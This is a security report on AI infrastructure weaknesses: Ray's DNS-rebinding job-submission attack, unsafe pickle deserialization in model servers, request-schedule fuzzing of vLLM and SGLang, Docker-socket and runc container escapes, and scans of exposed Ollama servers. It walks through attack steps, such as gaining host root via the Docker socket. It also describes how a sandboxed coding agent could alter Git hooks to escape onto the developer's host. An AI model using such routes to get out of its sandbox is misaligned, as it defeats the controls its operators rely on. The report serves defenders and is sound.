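Ray's developers had foreseen this and tried to refuse requests from browsers. Every web request includes a User-Agent header, which names the program that sent it. Ray rejected job submissions if this header began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. In a code comment, the developers described the test as "very weak" but hard for a browser to bypass. But Firefox and Safari, unlike Chrome, let a web page's script change the header.

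Changing the header was not enough, because browsers also stop a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another. The attack gets around this with DNS rebinding. DNS is the system that translates a site's name into a numerical address:

1. A developer opens a malicious page, or an ordinary page that shows a malicious advertisement. The browser looks up the site's name and loads the page from the attacker's server.
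2. The attacker, who controls the DNS answers for that name, changes the address to the one every computer uses for itself.
3. The page's script sends another request to the same name. The browser treats it as the same site, but the request now goes to Ray on the developer's laptop.
4. The script changes the User-Agent header, and Ray accepts the job.

Ray's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) reproduces, confirms that the attack also works through the developer's browser on Ray clusters elsewhere in a private company network. At the firewall, the traffic looks only like an employee visiting a website. To satisfy Anyscale's original condition, an operator would have had to keep Ray away from every machine used to browse the web, which is hard because people use Ray from their laptops.

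Jonathan Leitschuh, who developed the attack from an idea by Oligo Security's Avi Lumelsky, wrote that it may take a few attempts and that some corporate networks block DNS rebinding. The attack worked on several home networks. CISA has since added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue.

Version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, replaced the header test with checks on where a browser request comes from. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27482 Detail*, Ray up to version 2.53.0 blocked browser requests that create or change something but still allowed those that delete. If the dashboard was reachable, a malicious page could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to models, but it could not run code this way. Ray's developers fixed this in version 2.54.0.

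### Ray's token login

Version 2.52.0 also introduced the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. The operator creates a token, a long secret string, and copies it to every machine in the cluster and every computer that sends jobs. Ray then rejects any request without it.

The token also stops the browser attack, as Saglam explains in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026), because a malicious page cannot read or guess it. Langflow's login did not protect against CVE-2025-34291 because the browser attached the user's cookie to the attacker's request. During DNS rebinding, by contrast, the browser treats the request as going to the attacker's site, so it does not send Ray's cookies.

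Saglam's announcement described token authentication as "opt-out", but operators had to turn it on. Leitschuh reported this default as a separate flaw, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gives it a score of 9.3. An operator who upgraded to fix the browser attack but changed nothing else still had a cluster that ran code for anyone who could reach it.

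Later releases change the default in stages, according to Ray's documentation:

| Ray version | Token login |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Not available |
| 2.52.0 | Available, off by default |
| 2.59 | On by default when a script starts a cluster on its own machine. A cluster started from the command line uses a token if it finds one, and otherwise starts without a login and logs a warning |
| 2.61 | On by default for every cluster. The command-line start fails if there is no token |

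Operators can still turn off the login in 2.61, and some will be tempted to because an upgraded installation stops working until they copy the token to every machine.

The token never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text in the user's home folder. Unless the operator adds encryption, Ray also sends it over the network as plain text, so anyone who can intercept the traffic can copy it. All users share the same token, so Ray cannot give some users fewer rights than others, and the operator has to replace the token everywhere to remove one person's access.

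Operators still have to isolate the network, but a platform can do this for them. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a version of OpenShift AI, the company's commercial system for running AI software, that places Ray clusters in a controlled network by default. This gives the responsibility to people who know about networks, but only customers of such a platform benefit.

### Reading a message can run code

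Ray's documentation mentions another way to run code on a cluster, which is to send it a Python object. Model servers are also vulnerable to code sent this way.

When a model is too large for one process, several processes divide the work and constantly pass data to each other. The sender has to turn each object into a string of bytes (serialization), and the receiver has to rebuild the object from those bytes (deserialization). Some formats, such as JSON, can hold only data such as text, numbers and lists. Python's own format, pickle, can hold almost any Python object, which is convenient for developers who don't want to write conversion code for every type.

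Loading a pickle can run code because a pickled object is a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some objects can be rebuilt only by calling a function, so one possible instruction is to call a named function with given values. An attacker can write a pickle that names a function for starting other programs. The receiver calls that function while rebuilding the object, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late to prevent the call. Langflow's code checker had a similar flaw because it ran code in order to examine it.

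Pickle is safe enough between processes that trust each other, but dangerous when a process reads pickles from a network port that requires no login. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this problem in one AI project after another, first in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Llama Stack used ZeroMQ, a library for fast messaging between programs. The Python version of ZeroMQ has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, and its documentation says little about the risk.

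Oligo Security then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max server, the popular model server SGLang, and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve. Much of it had spread by copying. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security doesn't identify a source for NVIDIA's code, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient function themselves. Copied code is also harder to repair because a fix in the original project doesn't reach the copies.

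The developers chose different repairs:

| Software | CVE | Repair | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | JSON instead of pickle | Nothing reported |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | A new engine became the default | The old engine, V0, is still vulnerable |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Messages need a valid signature, from 0.18.2 | Anyone with the signing key |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | A data-only format instead of pickle, from 25.6 | Nothing reported |
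| SGLang | CVE-2026-3059, CVE-2026-3060 | Version 0.5.10 | Similar flaws in other components |
| Sarathi-Serve | None | None when Oligo Security published | The original flaw |

Replacing pickle removes the danger because the new format cannot express an instruction to call a function. Signing messages gives weaker protection. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver discards any message whose signature doesn't match. This stops a stranger from sending a harmful pickle, but an intruder who has stolen the key can still send one. DigiconAsia reports that vLLM's V0 engine remains vulnerable, so the new default does not protect operators who still select V0.

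The flaws also differ in how many installations they affect. Modular's server was vulnerable only if the operator had turned on an experimental feature, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, explains that the SGLang messaging component behind CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 accepted connections on every network interface without the operator's knowledge.

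Like Langflow's developers, SGLang's have fixed the same mistake in some places but not others. In 2025, Oligo Security considered their first fixes incomplete. According to CERT/CC, version 0.5.10 fixed the two flaws in the table and a script that unpickled saved request logs. CERT/CC then reported CVE-2026-7301, in the scheduler for generating images and other media. At the time, there was no patch and the maintainers had not replied. Another flaw, CVE-2026-14890, is in an optional backup system that, according to CERT/CC, also reads pickles from a network port without requiring a login.

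The pattern also extends beyond the projects that Oligo Security examined. LMCache is an add-on that lets model servers store and reuse earlier computations. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that unauthenticated attackers can run code on LMCache's multiprocess server if it listens on an address that other machines can reach (CVE-2026-105192). OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) attributes the flaw to unsafe deserialization. The Hacker News reported no fix, but OffSeq lists the affected versions as 0.3.9 up to but not including 0.5.6, which suggests that 0.5.6 contains one.

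These ports are for internal traffic, and an outsider can't use them if the operator has closed them off. But an intruder who has broken into a neighbouring machine, for example through Langflow, is already inside the network. If that network has no internal barriers, one vulnerable orchestration tool can give access to every model server that reads pickles.

### Faults that valid requests can cause

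Model servers combine many users' requests into batches to process them efficiently. They also keep a KV cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already read, and reuse parts of it when another request begins with the same text. A mistake in managing the batches or the cache can let one user's request affect another's, even without code execution.

In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes in vLLM and SGLang. Fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. Most fuzzers vary a single input, often by damaging it. The team's tool, GRIEF, varies a timed schedule of valid requests from several clients. It shifts the requests' timing, cancels some partway through and splices successful schedules together. It also monitors the server's delays and cache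 use, and builds on schedules that strain it.

Recognising a wrong answer is difficult because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it picks. GRIEF therefore repeats a suspicious request under controlled conditions and finds the first token at which the two answers differ. It then calculates

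Δ = log P(new token) − log P(original token)

using the probabilities from the repeat. If the original token was among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as chance. With natural logarithms, a Δ of 0.05 means that the new token was only about 5% likelier than the original, whereas a Δ of 3 means that it was 20 times likelier, which rounding cannot explain.

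Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each server, using a small model on a single high-end GPU. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type totals 13: seven cases of corrupted shared data, four of severe slowdown and two of crashes or hangs. The developers confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers.

The corruption faults are the most troubling because nothing appears to go wrong. In one test of CVE-2026-7141, the researchers gave a model school arithmetic problems while another client sent requests that triggered the fault. One problem asked for the sum of 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. When the problem ran alone, the model answered 87 in all ten trials. During the attack, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten, in the same fluent style. An ordinary request running at the same time did not have this effect.

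The attacker could not control which wrong answer the victim gave. When the researchers replaced the attacking text with two unrelated texts, the victim's corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. Zhao and colleagues write that a victim may repeat a value from another user's request, which would be a leak, but the arithmetic example shows only that a number was lost. Grading also caused some of the damage. In another example, the model worked out the correct answer, 20, then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space, and the grading program took the last number it found, 40, as the answer.

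The slowdown was more extreme. Eight clients were using a vLLM server and normally waited a median of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. A ninth client, the attacker, then began sending one valid type of request repeatedly, one at a time. In the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median of 18.8 seconds, and eventually none did. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the attacker stopped. The bottleneck was a single control loop that serves all users, not the GPU. The attacker's requests added work to the loop, and the operating system kept interrupting the loop.

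GRIEF took about two minutes to find a schedule of individually harmless requests that crashed the SGLang server. SGLang can load several adapters, which are small add-ons that specialise a model for different customers. Under the right mix of requests, its scheduler lost track of which adapters were loaded, and the program stopped.

None of these faults lets an attacker run code, read files or steal keys, and the attacker needs permission to use the model, so they are less serious than an unsafe pickle. But they are harder to defend against, because a firewall or login that blocks strangers doesn't stop a paying customer or a colleague. The faults matter most on servers shared by people who don't trust each other. The tests covered two servers under laboratory conditions, so they don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

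### Gateways have to be reachable

To stop the vLLM slowdown, an AI gateway such as LiteLLM would have had to recognise and reject the particular combination of settings in the request. The gateway already checks every user's key, budget and request rate, but a limit on simultaneous requests would not have helped, because the attacker never needed more than one.

Gateways are also targets. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on LiteLLM. An operator can't hide a gateway as thoroughly as a Ray cluster or a model server's internal ports, because every team and application that uses a model has to connect to it. Each of them also holds a virtual key, so any of them, or anyone who steals a key, can exploit a flaw that requires only a valid key.

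Code execution on a gateway is especially damaging because the gateway must send a real provider key with each request it forwards. As with Langflow's stored credentials, encrypting the keys in the database does not protect them from an intruder who runs code inside the gateway.

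## Configuration analysis: how control of a container becomes root on the host

An intruder who runs code in Langflow or LiteLLM usually controls one process in one container. They can steal whatever keys that container holds, but they don't yet control the host. Whether they can take over the host depends mostly on how the operator started the container, so researchers can often find out by reading configuration files.

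### From the Docker socket to root

The Docker daemon creates containers for anyone who can send it commands. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes the standard permissions as "all or nothing", because a program that can list the running containers can also create, change or delete them.

Suppose an operator has passed the Docker socket into a container, and an intruder takes over a program there that has permission to write to it. The intruder can then become root on the host in four steps:

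1. The intruder's code asks the daemon, through the socket, to create another container.
2. The request includes a host folder to share with the new container. Docker lets the caller name any folder, including the top one, which contains every file on the host.
3. The daemon runs as root, so it has permission to share that folder, and it creates the container as requested.
4. The intruder's code runs as root in the new container. By default, this account has the same user ID as root on the host, so the code can change any host file, including those that determine who may log in as root and which programs start with the machine.

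The intruder can reach the host's files without breaking out of the first container, because the daemon creates a second container with those files inside it. The first container's restrictions still work, but they don't apply to the second. Docker withholds some capabilities from the second container, but the intruder doesn't need them to change files and can also request a container that has them all.

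Docker documents this behaviour, which does not depend on a bug. It warns developers of web services that create containers to check every parameter a user sends, because a malicious user could otherwise make the daemon create any container they want.

Programs outside containers can gain root the same way. Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon*, a configuration check, notes that root and the "docker" group own the socket by default, and that any member of the group can gain elevated privileges. If an operator runs Langflow directly on the host from an account in that group, a flaw in Langflow can give an attacker root.

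The argument applies to an ordinary Linux server. Docker Desktop, the version for laptops, runs the daemon in a virtual machine, so an intruder becomes root only inside the virtual machine. They may still reach the folders the laptop shares with it.

### Read-only sockets, rootless mode, remapped accounts and filters

All four steps still work when the socket is mounted read-only, though some operators expect this option to limit the daemon to harmless queries. It only stops a program in the container from deleting or replacing the socket file. Sending commands through the socket doesn't change the file, so Linux allows it.

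Rootless mode blocks this route because the daemon and its containers run as an ordinary user. Root inside a container then has only that user's privileges on the host. An intruder who controls the socket can still read and change everything the user can, which on a dedicated AI server may include all the provider keys, workflows and model weights. To become root on the host, they need another flaw, such as one in the kernel.

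Docker can also map root inside containers to an unprivileged host account, but Docker's *Rootless mode* notes that the daemon still runs as root in this setup. The socket's default permissions prevent a remapped container from using it. To give a tool access, an operator has to loosen those permissions or exempt the tool's container from remapping. An intruder who takes over the tool can then ask the daemon for a new container that is exempt from remapping. Remapping therefore does little to protect the host from an intruder who can use the socket, though it does protect against containers that can't.

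Operators can also filter requests to the Docker daemon. A socket proxy, which is a separate program, receives a tool's requests and forwards only the permitted kinds. Alternatively, the daemon can pass each request to an authorization plugin, which approves or denies it.

A monitoring program only reads information, so a filter can block every request that creates or changes something. The filter closes the route to root, but keys may still leak because the daemon's reply to a query about a container can include its environment settings. The Kestra intruders used the socket to read those settings.

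A tool that starts containers is harder to restrict because the filter has to allow requests to create them. It must inspect each request and reject any that share sensitive folders or ask for extra privileges. As with Flowise's blocklist, the filter's author has to anticipate every dangerous option. Docker also passes plugins the body of a request only if the request labels it as text or JSON. When a caller opens a session inside a running container, the plugin receives the opening request but not the commands that follow.

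A bug in the daemon, CVE-2026-34040, let attackers bypass some plugins. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34040* explains that a crafted request could make the daemon pass the request to the plugin without its body. A plugin that checked the body for forbidden folders could then allow a request it should have blocked. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 and attributes it to an incomplete fix for a maximum-severity flaw from July 2024. Docker released another fix on 25 March 2026, in version 29.3.1 of Docker Engine, the package that contains the daemon. Installations without plugins were unaffected only because they had no filter to bypass.

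Docker Desktop's Enhanced Container Isolation feature can restrict socket commands, but Docker admitted that version 4.46.0 ignored the configuration for these restrictions (CVE-2025-10657).

### Why operators mount the socket

Build servers are a common reason to give containers access to the Docker socket. They package applications as images, the templates from which Docker creates containers. A build job that itself runs in a container needs access to a daemon or a separate build service to do this. Workflow tools such as Kestra can start a new container for each task. At Humboldt University, a manager program controls the model servers through Docker's API. Monitoring programs use the socket to list containers and read their logs.

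Operators can give a build job access only to BuildKit, Docker's build component, instead of the whole daemon. This is safer but still depends on BuildKit's own checks. In November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw that let a malicious BuildKit client change the attributes of files elsewhere on the host, which could give programs there elevated privileges.

Most AI tools don't need the Docker socket for their main work. Langflow runs custom Python in its own server process, LiteLLM forwards requests over the network, and vLLM and Ollama need a GPU, which Docker can provide without exposing the socket. An operator who finds the socket in one of these containers can usually remove it without losing any functionality.

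Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, have a better reason to use the host's Docker socket. Docker's *Isolation layers* notes that they often need to build images and run containers, but that mounting the socket would give them full access to the user's environment. The page describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a small virtual machine with its own Docker Engine.

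### Other settings with a similar effect

**A Docker interface on the network.** The daemon can accept commands over a network connection as well as through its socket, which lets an operator control a GPU server from a laptop. Anyone who can use this connection can follow the same four steps from another machine. The daemon will not start if an operator opens the connection without encryption and certificates, but a stolen client certificate still gives its holder control. A firewall that blocks other machines may not stop containers on the same host from connecting.

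Early versions of Docker listened by default on a network address that only the local machine could reach. Docker dropped this default in version 0.5.2 because a malicious web page could send it commands through the user's browser, much as a later attack did with Ray.

**Privileged containers.** Docker's default restrictions stop root in a container from opening the host's disks. Privileged mode removes this restriction, so an intruder can open a disk and change the host's files. Unlike the socket, this setting mainly helps an intruder who is already root in the container or can become root there. Operators often choose it to fix permission errors, including GPU errors, although GPU access doesn't normally require it.

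**Shared host processes.** A container can share the host's list of processes, which helps with monitoring and debugging. Sharing the list mainly exposes information, such as keys typed on a command line. If the operator also grants the container the capability to inspect and alter other processes, an intruder who is root in the container can insert code into a host process that runs as root.

The risk of mounting a host folder in a container depends on the folder. If a model server has write access to a folder of weights, an intruder can steal or replace the models but gains nothing else directly. Write access to a folder of scheduled tasks or start-up scripts can lead to root, because the host will eventually run what the intruder puts there. In a container with such a folder, Langflow's file-upload flaw could become a way into the host. Operators can also mount the Docker socket accidentally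 by sharing the whole folder that contains it.

In Kubernetes, an intruder who controls a container can become root on the host if the container's service account has too much power. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, on machines called nodes. Each pod has a service account, and by default Kubernetes places a token for this account inside the pod's containers. Many tokens allow very little, but if the account may create pods, an intruder can use its token to request a privileged pod or one that mounts a node's files. This can give the intruder root on the node, as access to the Docker socket does, and the intruder may be able to choose among many nodes. Administrators can block this with a policy that rejects such pods. An account that may read stored secrets can be equally damaging without giving root on any node, because the secrets may include credentials for cloud services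 and databases.

### Misconfigurations and vulnerabilities

All five of these settings and a mounted socket work as the developers intended. CVE-2026-34040 is different, because the operator configured a filter correctly but the daemon did not pass it the whole request. If an intruder could still become root with the same settings on fully updated software, the problem is the configuration, and the operator has to change it. A scanner that compares version numbers won't find this problem, but a tool that reads the configuration can.

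A vulnerability can have the same effect as a bad setting, even if the operator has made no mistake. In August 2025 Docker fixed CVE-2025-9074, which let a malicious container on Docker Desktop reach the Docker Engine and start more containers even if nobody had mounted the socket. Enhanced Container Isolation did not prevent this, and only an update could fix it.

Copying files between a host and a container has caused similar problems. On 24 November 2026 Docker fixed a flaw (CVE-2026-135124) that let a process in a container make a read-only host folder writable while somebody copied files into the container, so the copied files could change the folder. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* warns that a malicious container could use another flaw, CVE-2026-17106, which Docker fixed in August, to overwrite files on the host and possibly run code with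 the privileges of the user who ran the copy command. In both cases the attacker has to wait for somebody to start a copy.

### The runc flaws of November 2025

The Docker daemon uses a program called runc to set up a container's restrictions and start the first process inside. On an ordinary installation runc runs as root, and Podman and Kubernetes also use it by default, according to CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. In November 2025 runc's developers disclosed three flaws that let a malicious container escape while runc was setting it up.

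Linux presents many kernel settings as files in a folder called `/proc`, and some of them apply to the whole host. One names a program for the kernel to start whenever another program crashes, and the kernel starts it outside any container with full host privileges. An attacker who can change this setting can therefore run code as root on the host. To prevent this, runc hides some of the dangerous files and makes others read-only. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, explains how each flaw defeated these protections:

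- **CVE-2025-31133:** runc hides a file by placing the container's null device, an empty dummy file, over it. If an attacker replaced the null device with a link at the right moment, runc followed the link and gave the container write access to the file it pointed to.
- **CVE-2025-52565:** An attacker could use the same trick on the container's console, the device through which a user types commands.
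- **CVE-2025-52881:** An attacker could redirect information that runc itself was writing. One such piece of information is a label that tells AppArmor or SELinux, two Linux systems for restricting programs, which rules to apply. If it went to the wrong file, the container started without those rules. An attacker could also redirect a write to a dangerous kernel setting.

The attacks require the operator to start a container with mount settings chosen by the attacker. Those settings can come from a malicious image or from the instructions for building one. An intruder who has only broken into a running Langflow container can't use these attacks unless they can also start or build containers. The flaws matter more to services that run customers' images and to companies that build or run images from unknown sources.

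The standard protections differ in which flaws they stop:

| Protection | CVE-2025-31133 | CVE-2025-52565 | CVE-2025-52881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping container root to an unprivileged account | Stops it | Stops it | No protection listed |
| Running the container's programs as an ordinary user | Stops it | Stops it | No protection listed |
| Rootless containers | Stops it | Stops it | Stops most of it |
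| Docker's default AppArmor profile | Stops it on its own | No | No |
| Default SELinux policy | No | Should stop it on its own | No |

An attacker can use CVE-2025-52881 to switch off AppArmor or SELinux and then exploit one of the other flaws, so neither offers much protection against the combination.

Each flaw has a severity score of 7.3, but Sarai calculated that score for runc itself and expected a much higher one for Docker or Kubernetes, which accept requests over a network. CNCF adds that an attacker who escapes a container on a Kubernetes node may gain control of the program that manages all the node's pods, and from there possibly the whole cluster.

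Docker released an update with the fixes on the day of public disclosure. But runc's developers had known for some time that attacks like CVE-2025-52881 were possible and had discussed them at conferences. They were working on a more thorough defence when researchers reported the flaw. The developers also found similar mistakes in two other container runtimes, crun and youki.

LXC, another container system, appears to have similar bugs, but its developers do not count them as vulnerabilities. Their policy is that containers without remapped accounts are fundamentally insecure. Anyscale makes a similar argument about Ray. In both cases, the same behaviour gets a CVE number in one project but not in another.

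A related but much less serious runc flaw, with a severity score of 3.3, followed in June 2026. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, describes how a malicious image could make runc delete host files with one particular name or create a few fixed links in a host folder. The attacker could not choose where the links pointed. The flaw affected Podman and containerd, a container manager that many Kubernetes clusters use, but not Docker, which adds a protective layer on top of the image.

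### Why GPU containers need a privileged helper

A container normally can't access the host's GPU. Part of the GPU's driver is in the host's kernel and part is in libraries that programs load, and the two parts must match. An image that runs on many machines can't include the right libraries for all of them, so the NVIDIA Container Toolkit adds the GPU's device files and the host's matching libraries to each container as it starts. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host to do this, and it has them while it works with files from an image that a stranger may have written.

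CVE-2025-23266 resulted from this combination. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit uses hooks, programs that run at set points while a container starts. One hook ran with full privileges on the host but inherited its environment settings from the container image. Whoever writes an image can choose those settings, including one that tells Linux to load an extra library into a program. The hook ran in the container's own folder, so the library could come from the same image. A malicious image could therefore run its code as root on the host before the container had finished starting.

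INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* gives the flaw a score of 9.0. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8 and in version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs GPU support on Kubernetes nodes. Administrators who couldn't update could turn off the hook.

NVIDIA made the mistake that Wiz calls a "subtle misconfiguration", so for operators it was a vulnerability that could put them at risk even if they followed every instruction. As with the runc flaws, an intruder in an ordinary vLLM container could exploit it only by getting the host to start a malicious image. The greatest danger was to cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPU machines, where one customer could have taken over the host and reached the models and data of all the others.

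Wiz, which sells cloud security products, estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, as The Hacker News reports. This probably counts environments with a vulnerable toolkit, many of which may run only their own images. Wiz also concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding virtual machines between customers. The history of the toolkit supports this advice:

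| Flaw | Affected toolkit versions | Cause or effect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1 | A malicious image could gain access to the host's files |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Before the fix of February 2025 | NVIDIA's fix stopped adding certain libraries from the image by default |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | A privileged hook accepted settings from the image |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | An attacker could change something between a check and its use |

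AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, also attributes CVE-2024-0132 to a gap between checking a file and using it. An attacker can replace the file after a program confirms it is safe but before the program uses it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23359* shows that NVIDIA's fix for that flaw changed how the toolkit handles CUDA compatibility libraries, which help newer GPU programs run with older drivers. Judging by its name, the hook that caused the next flaw handled the same libraries, so the fix may have moved the risk elsewhere.

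NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260 on 1 July 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a score of 8.5 and possible code execution, but does not identify the file or setting an attacker would change. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists a fix in toolkit version 1.19.1 and no workaround. An operator who installed the 2025 fix and then stopped updating is therefore vulnerable again.

Macs have a related problem. Docker Desktop runs containers in a Linux virtual machine that normally can't use the Mac's GPU, so Docker Model Runner runs models in a sandboxed process on the Mac itself. In April 2026 Docker fixed two flaws in Model Runner that let code in a container run code on the host. An attacker could exploit one of them, CVE-2026-5843, by getting Model Runner to load a malicious model, according to heise online's *Error in Docker Model Runner allows sandbox escape on macOS*. Zero Day Initiative's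 *Docker Desktop for macOS Inference Server Permissive Allow List Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) reports that the sandbox was also too permissive. Code that escaped it had the current user's rights, so it could take the user's files and keys without being root.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaws of September 2026

Docker Sandboxes runs each coding agent in a virtual machine with its own kernel, so an agent that exploits runc or the kernel gains control only of that virtual machine. But the agent usually needs the developer's files, so the virtual machine shares the project folder with the host. In September 2026 Docker disclosed two flaws in the connections between the virtual machine and the host.

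The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes the more serious flaw, CVE-2026-77179, which scores 9.4 and affects Macs. When the file-sharing program on the Mac reopened a removed file, it looked up the old path and followed any links in it. Malicious code in the sandbox could replace a folder on that path with a link, then read or change files anywhere the user's account could. Docker's documentation had stated since March that the product did not follow links out of the project folder.

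The other flaw, CVE-2026-79994 (scored 8.7), was in a relay that connects the sandbox to sockets in the project folder. The relay checked that a socket was in the folder, then looked up its path again to connect. An attacker who replaced a folder with a link after the check but before the second lookup could reach a socket elsewhere on the host. Docker doesn't say which operating systems this affected. If it affected Linux, and the developer's account could use the host's Docker socket, an attacker might have reached that socket and used it to become root on the host, which the product is designed to prevent.

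Docker fixed both flaws in version 0.42.0, released on 7 September, and had not reported any exploitation by 17 September. A month earlier, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) had recorded a third problem with shared folders. If a developer attached a host folder as read-only, code in the sandbox could still write to it by another path.

Some ways out of the sandbox result from documented settings, so updates won't remove them. By default, the agent can change every file in the project folder, including Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer saves a version of the code. Docker warns that Git's usual list of changes doesn't show hooks, so an agent can alter one inside the sandbox and the developer then runs it on the host without noticing. Clone mode avoids this by giving the agent its own copy of the project, but the agent can still read the original folder, including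 any passwords or provider keys left there.

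## Internet scans: how many AI services can be reached

Code and configuration files show what an attacker could do to a Langflow server or a Docker host. Researchers scan the internet to find out how many such machines an attacker can reach. Published counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to 175,000, mostly because researchers count different things.

### How a scan works

A scan has up to four steps:

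1. The scanner tries to connect to a large number of internet addresses on particular ports, the numbered channels that separate a machine's services. Ollama normally uses port 11434, and the Ray dashboard uses 8265.
2. If something answers, the scanner tries to recognise the product from a page title, an icon or a typical phrase such as "Ollama is running".
3. It sends a harmless request without credentials, for example for the list of installed models. If the list comes back, that function has no login.
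4. It may also read a version number and compare it with the versions that known flaws affect.

Many researchers use a search engine such as Shodan, Censys or FOFA for the first two steps. These engines scan the internet continually and store the replies. This is quick, but the engine's mistakes in identifying products carry over into the researchers' results, and some of its records are out of date.

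The security company Intruder instead looked for site names that began with "ai" or "llm" or referred to popular AI tools. It found these names in public logs, which record the names on the certificates that websites need to encrypt their traffic. Intruder collected just over two million hosts and scanned about a million exposed AI services. This method can find services that share an address with other websites, but it misses servers that have no name.

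### Listed services and services that answer

The broadest academic survey used FOFA. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, wrote a search query for each of 15 products and found 320,102 services as of 20 April 2025. They checked samples by hand and judged that 2.8% of the results were not the product in question. They then sent requests without credentials:

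| Product | Listed by FOFA | Answered without credentials | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 22,831 | 14.7% |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 7 | 0.02% |
| Jupyter Notebook, for running Python in a browser | 24,531 | 1,626 | 6.6% |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 871 | 5.7% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 19 | 0.3% |
| llama.cpp, a model server | 4,234 | 319 | 7.5% |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 4 | 1.1% |

About 85% of the servers listed as Ollama servers did not answer. Some may have gone offline or been behind a firewall or login, and others may never have been Ollama servers. The researchers first tested a sample of 877 and received 309 replies, but 175 were canned text with no real information. They suspect these came from placeholder pages or defences against scanners.

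The ports also suggest that many of the entries were not ordinary Ollama servers. Only 32,355 used Ollama's default port, 11434, and more than 111,000 used ports outside the survey's ten most common. Operators can change the port, but few have a reason to. Machines that give scanners the same reply on many ports would explain the pattern better.

Duplicates inflated other counts. FOFA listed 6,206 services under a single domain with no apparent link to AI, all on two internet addresses. Nine such domains account for 7,171 of the 15,219 ComfyUI entries, or 47%. Hou and colleagues attribute this to hosting companies that reuse one template. Decoys could also explain it, since the same domains appeared to run several other AI products.

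A server that can be reached may not respond to every type of request. Of the listed Ollama servers, 22,503 disclosed their version, 7,001 returned their list of installed models and only 299 responded to a request to generate text. The last number may be too low, because a request to generate text must name a model installed on the server.

### Snapshots and running totals

Other researchers have counted Ollama servers repeatedly, with very different results. Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* reports just over 1,100 from a Shodan search, about 20% of which were hosting models that strangers could use. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, from the newsletter insecurestack, dates that search to September 2025 and reports more than 25,000 results from repeating it in April 2026. The newsletter attributes the increase both to growth in the number of servers and to Shodan becoming better at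 recognising Ollama, but repeating the search can't show how much each contributed.

Counts are lower when the scanner itself confirms that a server requires no login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 such instances in February 2026. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026.

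The largest numbers are running totals of every address where a scanner saw Ollama over a long period. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, Internet Measurement Conference 2026) reports 152,137 endpoints observed over 362 days. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) compares this total with the nearly 20,000 servers that Shodan listed. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, conducted with Censys, found 175,000 hosts over 293 days, but only about 23,000 of them were persistently present.

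A running total can count the same server several times because its address can change. Internet providers often give home connections a new address, and cloud companies reassign a departing customer's address to another customer. SentinelOne found that 32% of the hosts were on telecom and residential networks and another 32% were at the largest cloud companies. An address on one of these networks usually identifies only the provider, so researchers often can't warn the person who runs the server.

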